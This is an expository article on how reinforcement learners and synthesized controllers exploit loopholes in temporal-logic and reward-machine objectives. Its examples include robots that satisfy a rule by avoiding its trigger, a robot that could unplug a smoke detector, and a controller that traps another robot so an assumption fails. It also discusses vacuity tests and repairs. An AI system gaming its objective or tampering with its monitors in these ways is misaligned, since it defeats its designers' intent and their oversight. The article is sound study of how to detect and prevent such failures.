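# Loopholes that reinforcement learners exploit in temporal-logic and reward-machine objectives

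## How a formula becomes a learner's objective

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, the learner, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Engineers usually write the code that assigns rewards by hand, but some state the goal in a formal language instead. They may write a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about sequences of events, or a reward machine, a small finite-state machine that tracks the learner's progress through a task and gives rewards along the way.

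These objectives are exact in that a sequence of events either satisfies a formula or doesn't. But a learner can satisfy a formula without doing what the formula's author intended, or collect the reward that stands in for the formula without satisfying it.

### The learner and its reward

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the learner got there. For a warehouse robot, the state might include its position, its load and any waiting orders, and the actions might be to drive, pick up and put down.

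A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of taking each action. Running a policy produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and the return is their weighted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ is a number no greater than 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return. It isn't given the transition probabilities, so it has to try actions and observe what follows.

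Hand-made rewards are prone to reward hacking. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, borrowed the example of an office robot that earns a reward whenever it cleans up a mess, and so may learn to make messes first. They attributed the problem to a failure to capture a complex specification in the reward, and proposed writing the task as a temporal-logic formula and computing the reward from that. In their trials, a simulated robot learned faster this way, and its policies satisfied the tasks by a wider margin than policies trained on hand-made rewards. The comparison somewhat favors the temporal-logic learner, because it was trained on that same margin.

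The formula "the robot eventually cleans up every mess" is true or false of a whole run, so the robot gains nothing by making a second mess to clean up. This holds only if the reward also depends on whether the formula is true of the whole run. If an engineer instead gives a point for each completed clean-up, the robot again has an incentive to make messes, even though the formula hasn't changed.

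Researchers still argue for using logic to specify rewards. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (AAAI-26), Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) note that ill-defined rewards can cause unintended behaviour, and present temporal logic as a more structured way to write rewards. Their experiments measure task completion and learning speed, so they support the claim about unintended behaviour by argument rather than by experiment. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) likewise proposes more precise task definitions to help address underspecified objectives.

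Temporal logic can also specify tasks that require memory. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of travelling to a place and then coming back, which takes one line in temporal logic. A reward that depends only on the present state and action can't express this task, because the right reward at a point on the route depends on whether the learner is going out or coming back.

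### Writing the goal down

A formula doesn't mention coordinates or motor commands. It mentions facts such as "request" or "hazard", and a labelling function connects the two: given a state of the environment, it returns the set of facts true there. As the robot moves, the labelling function turns its run into a trace, a sequence of such sets. LTL adds four main operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→):

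- G p (always): p holds at this step and every later one.
- F p (eventually): p holds at this step or some later one.
- X p (next): p holds at the next step.
- p U q (until): q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it.

The delivery robot has two rules. G(request → F delivery) requires that a delivery eventually follows every request, and G(¬hazard) requires that the robot never enters a hazardous area. The specification's author could also write G(request → X acknowledge), which uses X to make the robot acknowledge a request one step after it arrives, or ¬delivery U pickup, which uses U to forbid any delivery before the first pickup.

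Suppose requests arrive at steps 2, 4 and 5, and the robot makes a single delivery at step 9. The delivery rule holds for all three requests, since the delivery comes after each of them. If the author wanted one parcel per request, the formula is wrong, but a reader can't tell that from its syntax.

The labels need as much care as the operators. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose pickup condition requires that the robot is within a set radius of the object, the object's ID is H123, and its weight is below 10. Engineers typically code such checks by hand, and Olivieri and colleagues warn that the usual practice of treating the labelling function as a black box invites errors. If "delivery" means only that the robot has reached the drop-off point, the robot can satisfy it repeatedly without carrying anything.

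### From formula to policy

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) describe the common four-step method in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. The engineer translates the formula into an automaton, combines the automaton with the environment, attaches rewards to the combination so that their total "(roughly)" captures satisfaction of the formula, and runs a standard learning algorithm on the result. Many later problems arise because the total reward captures satisfaction only approximately.

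An **automaton** is a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace one label set at a time. The robot's two rules together need three states. In "clear", the robot owes no delivery. A request without a delivery at the same step moves the automaton to "owing", and a delivery moves it back. A hazard at any time moves it permanently to "failed".

The automaton also needs an acceptance condition, a rule for deciding which traces satisfy the formula. An endless trace has no last state to inspect, so LTL automata commonly use the Büchi condition: the automaton accepts if its run visits an accepting state infinitely often. Here "clear" is the accepting state. A robot that serves every request keeps coming back to it, while a robot that ignores some request for ever stays in "owing" from then on. (A robot that never receives a request never leaves "clear", and so passes too. That is vacuous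 satisfaction.)

Some goals need a more elaborate machine. One example is FG docked, which requires the robot to eventually park at its dock and stay there. No finite stretch of the trace can show that it has parked for good, because it might drive off at the next step. Deterministic Büchi automata, which never have a choice of transitions, can't express every such goal, as Hahn, Perez and colleagues explain in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Automata with unrestricted nondeterminism don't suit a learner either, because picking the right branch can require knowledge of the future.

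The compromise is the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. It has an initial part and a deterministic final part, which contains all the accepting states. "Guess" transitions lead from the first part to the second without reading a label. *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, by Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, gives a construction in which the automaton guesses which "always" parts of the formula will hold from some point on, and the final part checks the guess.

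Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) work through a goal of the same form as FG docked in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*. The automaton waits in its first state and can jump to an accepting state at any time. After the jump, a single step away from the dock sends it to a dead end. The learner chooses when to jump, and jumping commits it to staying docked from then on. If it jumps too early, the run fails.

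The engineer now combines the environment and the automaton into a product, whose states are pairs such as "robot in aisle 7, owing". When the robot acts, the environment's transition probabilities determine which state it reaches, and the label of that state determines how the automaton moves. Each guess transition becomes an extra action. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses a definition in which this action leaves the robot where it is and changes the automaton's state with probability 1.

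An environment with 400 states and an automaton with three give a product with at most 1,200 states. The product is larger than the environment, but the learner needs no memory of its own, because the automaton state in each pair records whatever matters about the past.

The remaining step is to reward acceptance. For LTLf, the version of the logic interpreted over finite traces, Adalat and Belardinelli describe the standard construction, which gives a reward of 1 in accepting states and 0 elsewhere. Another option is a sparse reward, given only at the end of the episode and only if the whole trace satisfies the formula. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that this sparse reward is faithful for a fixed number of steps, because expected reward is then proportional to the satisfaction probability (the chance that a run of the policy satisfies the formula), so the policy that maximizes one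 maximizes the other. However, the learner gets no feedback until the episode ends. Once the reward is defined, an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each product state, can learn the policy.

### Reward machines

With a reward machine, the designer specifies the states and the reward for each transition directly, without writing a formula. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that must fetch coffee and bring it to a desk in an office without stepping on the decorations. The machine has two non-terminal states, u₀ when the robot has no coffee and u₁ when it does. Reaching the coffee moves the machine from u₀ to u₁ and gives no reward. In u₁, reaching the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the episode with a reward of 0, and any other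 event leaves the machine's state unchanged. Entering the office is therefore rewarded only when the robot has coffee. As before, the learner chooses its actions based on both the environment state and the machine state.

Definitions of reward machines vary a little. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives the machine explicit accepting and rejecting states and treats each state as a record of the learner's progress toward the goal. Olivieri and colleagues note that the automaton of an LTLf formula is a simple reward machine with a yes-or-no reward. Reward machines in general can assign any reward to any transition, but they can't count without limit because they have finitely many states.

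### Where the author's intent gets lost

Between what the author wants and what the robot learns, meaning can leak away at three points.

One gap lies between the author's intent and the formula, including its labels. Specification gaming is usually defined as behaviour that meets the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). When the specification is a temporal formula, such behaviour is called a specification loophole here. An example is a robot that answers three requests with one parcel.

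Some flaws in a formula give the learner nothing to exploit. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes a task in which the learner must pass through a middle region to reach a goal. The region specified in the formula contains a trap, and a learner that enters it can't get out to finish the task. The formula is logically correct but too coarse to guide learning.

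Intent can also be lost when a formula defined over endless traces is used to train a learner on finite episodes. G(request → F delivery) describes a run without end, but if training stops after 200 steps, a request at step 199 may leave no time for a delivery. The designer has to decide whether that counts as a failure, a success or an interruption, and each choice gives the learner a different incentive in the last few steps.

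The remaining loophole arises when acceptance is translated into reward. Hahn and colleagues compare a safe policy, which is certain to make an accepting transition every ten steps, with a risky one, which makes an accepting transition at every step but has a 0.5 chance of never making any. The safe policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the risky one with probability 0.5. But if each accepting transition earns one point of reward, the risky policy averages 0.5 points per step and the safe one only 0.1. A learner that chooses the risky policy is exploiting a translation gap, meaning that it earns the best return although another policy satisfies the formula with higher probability.

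More careful engineering can't close every such gap. Alur and colleagues proved that some LTL formulas have no optimality-preserving translation into a discounted reward machine. They call a translation optimality-preserving if it constructs the new objective without knowing the transition probabilities, and every best policy for that objective is also a best policy for the original specification, whatever the probabilities are.

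Comparing satisfaction probabilities helps distinguish a loophole from a gap. If the learner's policy satisfies the formula as often as any policy could and the author still dislikes the behavior, the problem is a loophole. The fault is in the formula or the labels, and further training will only make the robot better at the wrong task. If another policy would satisfy the formula more often, even though the learner has found the highest return, the problem is a gap, and the reward has to change but the formula can stay. Trouble at the end of an episode can be either. An author who chooses to interpret the formula over finite runs and dislikes the result has a loophole, while one who still intends it to apply to infinite runs but trains on truncated ones may have a gap. With a hand-drawn reward machine, the comparison is possible only once the author separately defines success.

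An author who builds an objective step by step meets the main patterns in roughly this order:

| What the author does | What the learner can do | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a conditional duty | Avoid the trigger, so that no duty arises | Specification loophole |
| Makes the duty depend on an assumption | Make the assumption false | Specification loophole |
| Writes an "eventually" goal | Put the goal off | Specification loophole |
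| Chooses where the episode ends | Profit from the cut | Either |
| Pays reward for acceptance | Earn more while satisfying the formula less often | Translation gap |
| Adds shaping, an extra reward for progress | Collect the extra reward without finishing | Translation gap |

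## Writing conditional rules when the learner can avoid the trigger

The delivery robot's main rule, G(request → F delivery), is a conditional rule in which a request triggers a duty to deliver. The robot can satisfy it by delivering or by behaving so that no request ever comes.

This works because "request → F delivery" is equivalent to "¬request ∨ F delivery", which means that either there is no request at this step or a delivery follows. On a trace without requests, the first half is true at every step, so the whole formula is true whether or not a delivery occurs.

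Suppose orders appear on a screen by the loading bay, and the labelling function marks "request" only when the robot is near enough to read the screen. A robot that parks at the far end of the warehouse never has a request in its trace. Under a sparse acceptance reward, it earns 1, the same as a robot that serves every customer. If each trip carries a 1% chance of straying into a hazard, the parked robot keeps both of its rules with probability 1, while a robot that makes 20 trips keeps them with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. A learner that maximizes satisfaction probability should therefore park, and better training will only make it learn to do so sooner.

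### Testing whether a rule did any work

Engineers met this problem earlier in model checking, where a program checks whether every possible run of a design satisfies a formula. Sometimes a design passes only because the trigger can't occur in it, perhaps through a mistake in the model, and the engineer learns nothing about the response from the pass. This is called vacuity. Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh published an efficient way to detect it in 1997, and Kupferman and Vardi were among those who broadened the method. In *Vacuity in practice* (2015), Ben-David, Copty and colleagues singled out a form they call temporal antecedent failure, which extends the simple case of a trigger that never comes true to triggers that unfold over several steps. Their method detects it using the automaton built for the original formula, so the check adds almost nothing to the running time.

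The basic test for vacuity replaces one part of the formula with whichever constant, true or false, can only make the formula harder to satisfy. To test "delivery" in G(request → F delivery), the tester replaces it with false, since a delivery can only help satisfy the rule. The result is G(request → F false). Because "false" never happens, this reduces to G(¬request), which means no request may ever occur. If a trace satisfies both the original rule and this harder one, the delivery played no part in its success.

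The parked robot's trace passes the harder formula, so it satisfies the original rule only vacuously. The trace of the robot that answers three requests with one parcel fails the harder formula, so the delivery contributed to satisfying the original rule, though the test doesn't measure how much.

The result also depends on which half of the rule the tester audits. To audit "request", the tester replaces it with true, because extra requests can only make the rule harder to satisfy. The rule becomes GF delivery, which on an endless trace means that deliveries never stop. The parked robot fails this, so the tester concludes that "request" mattered. In a sense it did, since the absence of requests made the original rule true, but an author who audited only the trigger would miss the avoidance.

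Auditing the trigger catches a different fault, so catching both faults requires auditing both halves of the rule. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, give an example involving synthesis tools, which build a controller directly from a formula. In the example, an arbiter shares one resource between two processes. It must never grant access to both at once, and it must eventually grant every request. One controller that meets this specification alternates access between the processes forever without checking for requests. It would behave correctly even if requests came at every step, so it passes the harder formula, and the test marks "request" as idle.

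All these tests depend on how the formula is written. Petric Maretic, Torabi Dasthi and Basin (2015), in *Semantic Vacuity*, object that rewriting a formula into an equivalent one can change the verdict. For instance, "F delivery" means the same as "delivery ∨ X F delivery" (a delivery now, or one later). If a tester replaces the first "delivery" in the second version with false, a trace in which the robot delivers later still passes. The test then marks that occurrence as vacuous, even though the robot made the delivery. A vacuity verdict is therefore a reason to inspect the trace, and an author who wants to compare verdicts across formulas should write them all the same way.

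### From one trace to a policy

A policy can produce many traces, and the trigger may occur on only some of them. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) extends the replacement test to learned policies with three measures.

The conditional vacuity score is the share of satisfying runs on which the audited part did no work. For a policy π and an audited part ψ,

V(π) = 1 − Pr[ψ mattered on the run | the run satisfies the formula].

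If 80 runs out of 100 satisfy the delivery rule, and the delivery mattered on 20 of those, the score is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. The score excludes the 20 failed runs so that a policy doesn't look better just because it often triggers the duty and then fails to fulfill it. A policy that never satisfies the formula has no score.

The environment can also cause a high score. If no customer ever orders anything, every policy scores 1. So Bacchiani also computes an environmental floor, the lowest score a policy can have while satisfying the formula with at least a set probability. In a small environment, a computer can find the floor exactly by going through the possible plans or solving a series of linear programs. When the floor is 0 and the learner scores 1, the learner could have chosen a policy that exercised the rule but didn't.

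The remaining measure compares a policy with its peers, the other learned policies whose satisfaction probability is within 0.02 of its own and whose ordinary task return differs from its own by at most 5% of the range between the lowest and highest returns. The policy's excess is its score minus the peers' average score. A positive excess means that the learner avoids the trigger more than similarly successful learners do. If all learners avoid the trigger equally, the excess is zero for each of them, so the measure can reveal differences between training methods but not a habit they share.

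### What the learners did

Bacchiani's main test used FrozenLake, a standard small grid in which the learner must walk from a start to a goal without falling into a hole. The formula was

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset),

where ∧ means "and". Reaching the goal and staying out of the holes make up the usual task. The last part is a conditional duty: one square on the map carries the label "act", and a learner that steps on it must later visit a square labelled "reset".

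Two paths reach the goal in eight moves without touching a hole. One crosses the act square and later the reset square. The other avoids the act square, so it never has to reset. Both satisfy the formula with certainty and earn the same task return. Replacing "reset" with false turns the last part of the formula into G ¬act. The path that crosses the act square then fails, so it needed the reset to satisfy the original rule. The path that avoids the act square still passes, so it satisfies the reset rule vacuously. A policy can therefore satisfy the formula with certainty while having zero probability of triggering the rule.

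Bacchiani trained 50 learners under each of three reward schemes, with a different random seed for each learner. The first scheme gave only the ordinary task reward, without using the formula. The second gave the sparse acceptance reward, and the third gave the acceptance reward plus shaping. The learners used Q-learning, with a table entry for each combination of state, action and time step.

| Reward | Learners that avoided the trigger | Mean excess | 95% interval |
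|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse acceptance | 44 of 50 | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 |
| Task reward only | 28 of 49 | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 |
| Acceptance with shaping | 24 of 50 | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

The excess figures and the 44 positive values under sparse acceptance come from Bacchiani. The counts of avoiders follow from those figures. Moves on this map are deterministic, so a fixed policy always takes the same path and scores either 0 or 1, and the means are possible only if about this many learners scored 1. One task-reward learner never satisfied the formula, so it has no score.

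Shaping lowered vacuity relative to the other schemes, but about half of the shaped learners still avoided the trigger. More than half of the learners whose reward was unrelated to the formula also avoided it. Some avoidance is due to chance because the two paths were equally good, but the sparse reward raised the rate from roughly half to nearly nine in ten.

Why it did so isn't settled. Both paths are optimal under the sparse reward, so the reward doesn't favor either. A likely explanation is that the learner moves largely at random early in training. A random walk that reaches the goal without touching the act square earns the reward, while one that touches it earns nothing unless it also reaches the reset square afterwards. The learner would then earn its first reward on the avoiding path, and once it has found one optimal path, it has little reason to look for another.

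Bacchiani reran the experiment with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, with other learning rates and exploration schedules, and with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, to check whether the result depended on the original settings. The evidence still comes from one formula on one map, and no other task in the study showed such a difference between reward schemes.

In Taxi, another standard grid, the learner picks up a passenger and drops them off. Bacchiani added a rule that if a maintenance warning comes on, the taxi must visit a maintenance location before the episode ends. He trained five learners per reward scheme on episodes of 22 steps. All fifteen completed the pickup and drop-off and avoided the situation that sets off the warning, so every learned policy satisfied the maintenance rule vacuously. Because the learners all behaved alike, Bacchiani classes the result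 as "invariance", his label for cases in which the environment fixes the role of a rule. But the label also applies when every learner merely happens to behave alike, so this result doesn't establish that the map forced them to avoid the warning.

The results in OfficeWorld were more mixed. The learner collects coffee and mail in either order and takes both to an office, and the formula lists the two orders as alternatives. Every policy satisfied the formula with certainty and earned the same return. Each alternative went unused in roughly half of the runs, and the reward scheme made no detectable difference. In a variant that audited the rule against stepping on decorations, a detour let every learner avoid them without losing reward, so this rule didn't reveal a difference between the reward schemes either.

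The problem does not arise when avoiding the trigger would break another rule in the same formula, as in a simulated water tank. The controller must keep the water level between two limits by opening and closing a valve, and whenever it switches the valve, it must hold the new setting for a while. The switch is the trigger for the hold rule. Learners trained on the formula triggered this rule on essentially every successful run, because the tank's dynamics force the controller to switch to keep the water within the limits.

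Bacchiani could compute floors and compare learners with a known optimum because all of these tasks are small enough to solve exactly. In a large environment, the floor and the matching would both be estimates. It is not known whether learners with neural networks avoid triggers at close to the FrozenLake rate, though neural networks that learn from fixed examples do show a similar preference.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, removed every label for the digit 6 from a standard collection of handwritten digits and instead gave the network the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, then the image is a 6. The network can satisfy this rule by learning to recognize 6s or by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9. Networks trained with five existing methods all recognized 0% of the 6s. One of them still satisfied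 the rule on 97% of the 6s, entirely by not classifying the upside-down images as 9s. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, ran a similar test on seven systems. Four recognized 0% of the 6s, one recognized 8%, and the other two recognized more than 90%.

Once the network stops answering "9" for upside-down images, the rule is true and provides no further signal about what a 6 looks like. This shows that training can satisfy a conditional rule by making its condition false, even when the network could easily learn to make the conclusion true. An image classifier doesn't act in an environment, so the result isn't evidence about reinforcement learners as such.

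### When avoidance is what the author wanted

A robot with the rule G(fire → F extinguish) does best if it never starts a fire. It then satisfies the rule vacuously by every measure above, but nobody would want to retrain it. Since good behaviour can score as badly as shirking, it is unclear whether vacuity is a fault at all.

Ben-David and colleagues note that people who use model checking to verify real systems don't regard every vacuity as a problem. But they report that, in their experience, temporal antecedent failure always indicated a problem in the model, its environment or the formula. A policy that avoids its trigger looks like a textbook case of antecedent failure, so the robot's avoidance might seem to be a problem too.

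A model checker examines everything the design and its surroundings can do, and an engineer who writes a conditional rule normally expects the condition to arise somewhere. If it can't, someone has made a mistake. A learned policy, however, produces only some of the behavior its environment allows. The trigger can occur on the FrozenLake map, but most of the sparse-reward learners avoided it, which can be exactly what the rule's author intended.

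Whether avoiding the trigger is a problem depends on whether the rule's author would lose anything if the trigger never occurred. The building's owner loses nothing if there are no fires, but the delivery robot has no purpose without requests. The two formulas have the same shape, and the two robots' traces would too, so no test on formulas or traces can distinguish these cases. Kress-Gazit and Torfah make the same point about specifications in general, arguing that completeness depends on what the designer intended and so cannot be formally defined. This also limits the FrozenLake result. The 44 avoiders show that a learner will readily avoid triggering a rule, but nobody had reason to mind, because "act" and "reset" are labels with no purpose behind them. The unused branch in OfficeWorld is clearly harmless, since the formula offered a choice and the learner took one of the options.

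Avoiding the trigger can cause problems even when the trigger is something bad. A robot that never saw a fire in training has had no practice at putting one out, and its perfect satisfaction record doesn't show how it would respond if someone else started one. If the label "fire" comes from a smoke detector, the robot can also keep fires out of the trace by unplugging the detector. An author who wants no fires should state that as a separate rule, using a label that the robot can't tamper with, and then test the robot's response to fires separately.

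### Repairs and their costs

When avoiding the trigger defeats a rule's purpose, as with the delivery rule, the most direct repair is to require the trigger by adding F request to the formula. Learners can meet this kind of requirement. When Bacchiani gave FrozenLake learners an objective that required a visit to the act square, all 50 learned to satisfy it, even under the sparse reward.

However, the learner alone controls whether it visits a square, while requests come from customers. If nobody orders anything in one shift out of five, no policy can satisfy the new formula with probability above 0.8, and the robot gets no reward for a shift without orders, however well it behaves. If the robot can cause requests, it now has a reason to do so, and the same repair to the fire rule would reward starting fires. A single request also satisfies F request, after which the robot can go and park.

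An author can instead add the outcome as a separate goal, such as F delivery, which the parked robot fails to meet. But this goal doesn't mention requests, so a robot can meet it and keep carrying parcels nobody ordered, just as the arbiter ignores its inputs.

Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest joining the arbiter's two halves with "if and only if", which for the robot would give G(request ↔ F delivery). Taken literally, this is too strong, because any step without a request would rule out every later delivery, and the next request could never be met. The safest way to satisfy the formula is to have no requests and no deliveries, which is the parked robot's behavior again. A better addition is ¬delivery U request, which forbids deliveries before the first request and requires that a request occur. However, it covers only the first delivery, and it penalizes quiet shifts just as F request does.

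The author could also keep the formula unchanged and add a bonus when the robot exercises the rule. Suppose a satisfying run earns 1, plus 0.5 if the robot served a request during it. A robot that parks earns 1. A robot that serves requests but satisfies the formula on only 80% of its runs earns 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so the learner favors serving requests. That may be what the author wants, but the reward no longer ranks policies by satisfaction probability, so the author has replaced a loophole with a translation gap. A bonus for each request served would be worse, because it would give the robot an incentive to generate requests, much as a reward per clean-up gives the office robot an incentive to make messes.

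Li and colleagues tried a subtler version of this idea on their digit task. They wrote the rule as "not a 9 upside down, or a 6", gave each half its own adjustable weight, and trained the weights along with the network, so that training could keep track of which half was making the rule true for a given image. The resulting network recognized 97.7% of the 6s without any labels for them. In Takemura and Inoue's test, which used 10,000 training examples and five passes, the same method recognized none. A difference in set-up may explain the gap, but with results this far apart, the method isn't reliable enough to use without testing it first.

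Only two systems did well in that test. DeepStochLog recognized 97.7% of the 6s, and Takemura and Inoue's own system recognized 92.3%. On a different collection of digits, their scores fell to 56.6% and 42.4%. Takemura and Inoue credit their result partly to a design that ties each output of the network to one definite logical fact, so that the network can't satisfy a rule by spreading probability over several facts. They concede that this can't be the whole explanation, because another system with such a design learned nothing.

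*Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems* (2017), by Bloem, Chockler and colleagues, describes a synthesis tool that prefers controllers that exercise their rules. It looks for a controller with at least one "interesting witness" for each harder version of the formula. An interesting witness is a run on which the part of the formula being checked matters. The tool can then produce controllers with more such runs, and the user decides when to stop. This decision is needed because some specifications allow an infinite chain of ever more interesting systems, as *Vacuity in synthesis* explains. The same work presents as a conjecture the idea behind the approach, that a system that satisfies its formula non-vacuously is likely to be closer to what the user meant.

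The last option is to prevent the learner from controlling the trigger. During training, the engineer can have requests reach the robot wherever it is, or start some episodes with the automaton already in "owing", so that the robot begins with a delivery outstanding. The formula doesn't change, and the robot gains nothing by avoiding requests or prompting them. For testing, Bacchiani similarly recommends preferring the policy that exercises the rule when two are equally successful, and adding scenarios that force the trigger, since there is otherwise no evidence of how a policy that has always avoided the trigger would respond to it.

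Forcing the trigger requires a simulator in which the engineer can set it off at will, and forced requests that resemble the real ones. The tests give limited assurance, since a hundred forced requests without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. A robot that has learned to serve every forced order may also park where it can't see the screen once it is back in the real warehouse. The engineer therefore needs to force the trigger to check that the robot can serve orders, and also needs to measure vacuity in runs where the robot is free to avoid the trigger.

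## Writing assumptions when the learner can make them false

A conditional rule can also cover a whole run. Suppose the delivery robot shares a narrow aisle with a restocking cart. The robot can't deliver if the cart never leaves the aisle, so the author writes GF clear → GF delivery, where "clear" marks the steps at which the aisle is empty. If the aisle is clear infinitely often, the robot must deliver infinitely often. The robot can satisfy this rule without making any deliveries by parking in the aisle permanently, because the aisle is then never clear again and the "if" part is false.

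GF clear is an assumption about the environment, and GF delivery is a guarantee the robot must meet in return. A robot that avoids requests escapes only the deliveries nobody asks for, while one that breaks the assumption also escapes those customers are already waiting for.

### From assumptions to a controller

Engineers often write such specifications in GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, a fragment of LTL whose core has the form

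(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ).

The a's are events that the environment should keep causing, and the g's are the robot's goals. Either side can also restrict the starting state and what may change from one step to the next.

GR(1) is popular for reactive synthesis, which treats building a controller as a game against the environment and looks for a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. If no such strategy exists, the specification is unrealizable. Synthesis time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula for full LTL, but it is polynomial in the number of states for GR(1). In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) wrote 7 assumptions and 12 guarantees for a toy forklift, and their tool produced a 3,412-state controller in about two seconds on a laptop.

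Synthesis works like an exhaustive optimizer. Any strategy that makes the formula true counts as a solution, and the formula does not rank the intended strategy above the others.

### The maze

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show what this leads to in a maze of six cells that two robots share:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Upper row** | Robot's goal | Passage | Other robot's goal |
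| **Lower row** | Other robot's goal and start | Passage | Robot's goal and start |

Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the robots can move between the rows only through the middle column. At each turn the other robot moves first, by at most one cell, and the robot sees that move before making its own. Neither can enter an occupied cell. The robot must visit both of its goals infinitely often. This is impossible if the other robot stays in the passage forever, so the specification assumes that the other robot also visits both of its own goals infinitely often.

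The intended strategy is to take turns. The robot waits in the lower right until the other robot has gone up through the passage. It then moves into the lower middle cell and waits there until the other robot reaches the upper right, which leaves the way to the upper left free. The two later come back down the same way.

The synthesis tool slugs returned a different strategy. If the other robot goes up through the passage, the robot drives to the lower left cell and stays there forever. The other robot can then never visit that goal again, so the assumption is false and the formula holds. If the other robot doesn't set out immediately, the robot parks in the passage and shuts the other robot in. Either way, the robot satisfies its specification without ever reaching the upper left.

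Majumdar and colleagues then enlarged the maze. They also built a version in which the other robot can move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, so the robot cannot block it. The table gives the number of states in each controller.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Their algorithm | Standard, blocking impossible | Theirs, blocking impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | 46 | 35 | 50 |
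| 3 × 10 | 34 | 1,401 | 1,119 | 1,513 |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 5,799 | 3,926 | 6,000 |
| 25 × 2 | 94 | 2,144 | 744 | 2,318 |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | 14,259 | 4,938 | 15,465 |

The standard algorithm blocked the other robot in all five mazes where blocking was possible. It gives each winning state a rank and builds a controller that moves towards lower ranks. A state from which the robot can force its way to a goal can have the same rank as one from which it can only keep the assumption false, so the algorithm can't use the ranks to steer the robot to the goal. Blocking also takes far fewer states than taking turns, but that isn't why the algorithm chooses it.

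Majumdar and colleagues remark that tools such as slugs regularly produce strategies of this kind, but their measurements cover only variants of one maze. Their three other benchmarks contain no "infinitely often" assumptions for a strategy to violate.

### Leaving the other party a way to succeed

Their repair adds a requirement that they call non-conflictingness. After every finite history that the robot's strategy allows, the other robot must still have some way to satisfy the assumptions made about it, though it may fail to do so through its own choices. Parking in the lower left violates this requirement as soon as the robot commits to staying.

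The new algorithm changes what counts as a winning state. If the robot can keep the assumption unmet from a state, that state now counts only if there is also a path to the robot's goal with the other party's help. If the robot could meet its own goals while the other party missed some of its own, the algorithm adds the missed goals to the robot's list. This leaves the formula's meaning unchanged, because A → (G ∧ A) is equivalent to A → G, but it gives the search more targets. The worst-case complexity grows at the same rate as the standard algorithm's, but on the 3 × 20 maze the new algorithm took 201 seconds and the standard one took 21.

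The requirement guarantees that the other party has some way to succeed, but the other party may not be able to use it. Majumdar and colleagues give an example with two robots, the first of which has to recharge in the lower left before it can go to the upper right. Under the turn-taking strategy, the second robot waits in the lower middle cell for the first to reach the upper right, which blocks the first robot's path to its charger. Both robots then wait forever, and the formula still holds.

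### Why one trace can't reveal blocking

Suppose the other robot never leaves its starting cell, and the robot waits in the lower right throughout. The assumption fails, but whether the robot is at fault depends on what it would have done if the other had moved. The same trace could come from a policy that would have taken turns or from one that would have let the other robot up and then occupied the lower left for good. Only the turn-taking policy is non-conflicting.

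Non-conflictingness is therefore a branching-time property, which means it depends on the tree of possible continuations at each point. An LTL formula expresses a linear-time property, which sorts single traces into good and bad, and a system has the property if all its traces are good. Removing traces from such a system preserves the property. But a system stops being non-conflicting if it loses the only branch on which the other robot could have succeeded. No set of good traces can capture this, so no rewriting of the GR(1) formula, in LTL or as an automaton over traces, can express the requirement. In the branching-time logic CTL*, the requirement for a single assumption is AG EF a, which means that from every reachable point, some path leads to a.

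Any reward computed from the trace, including the sparse acceptance reward and any reward machine that reads only labels, must be the same for both policies on this run. Their rewards can still differ over many runs if the other robot moves at random. Suppose the other robot makes each of its available moves with some fixed positive probability, and the robot's policy has finite memory. If a route to the other robot's goals stays open from every point the two can reach, its random moves will reach those goals again and again. The policy is then non-conflicting exactly when the assumption holds with probability 1. The engineer can replace GF a → GF g with GF a ∧ GF g, and a policy that blocks will satisfy the new formula with probability zero.

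This works less well if the other robot follows a fixed routine, breaks down, or is also learning. The other robot may then miss its goals even when nobody is in its way, and the first robot loses reward for a failure it didn't cause.

### Other treatments of assumptions

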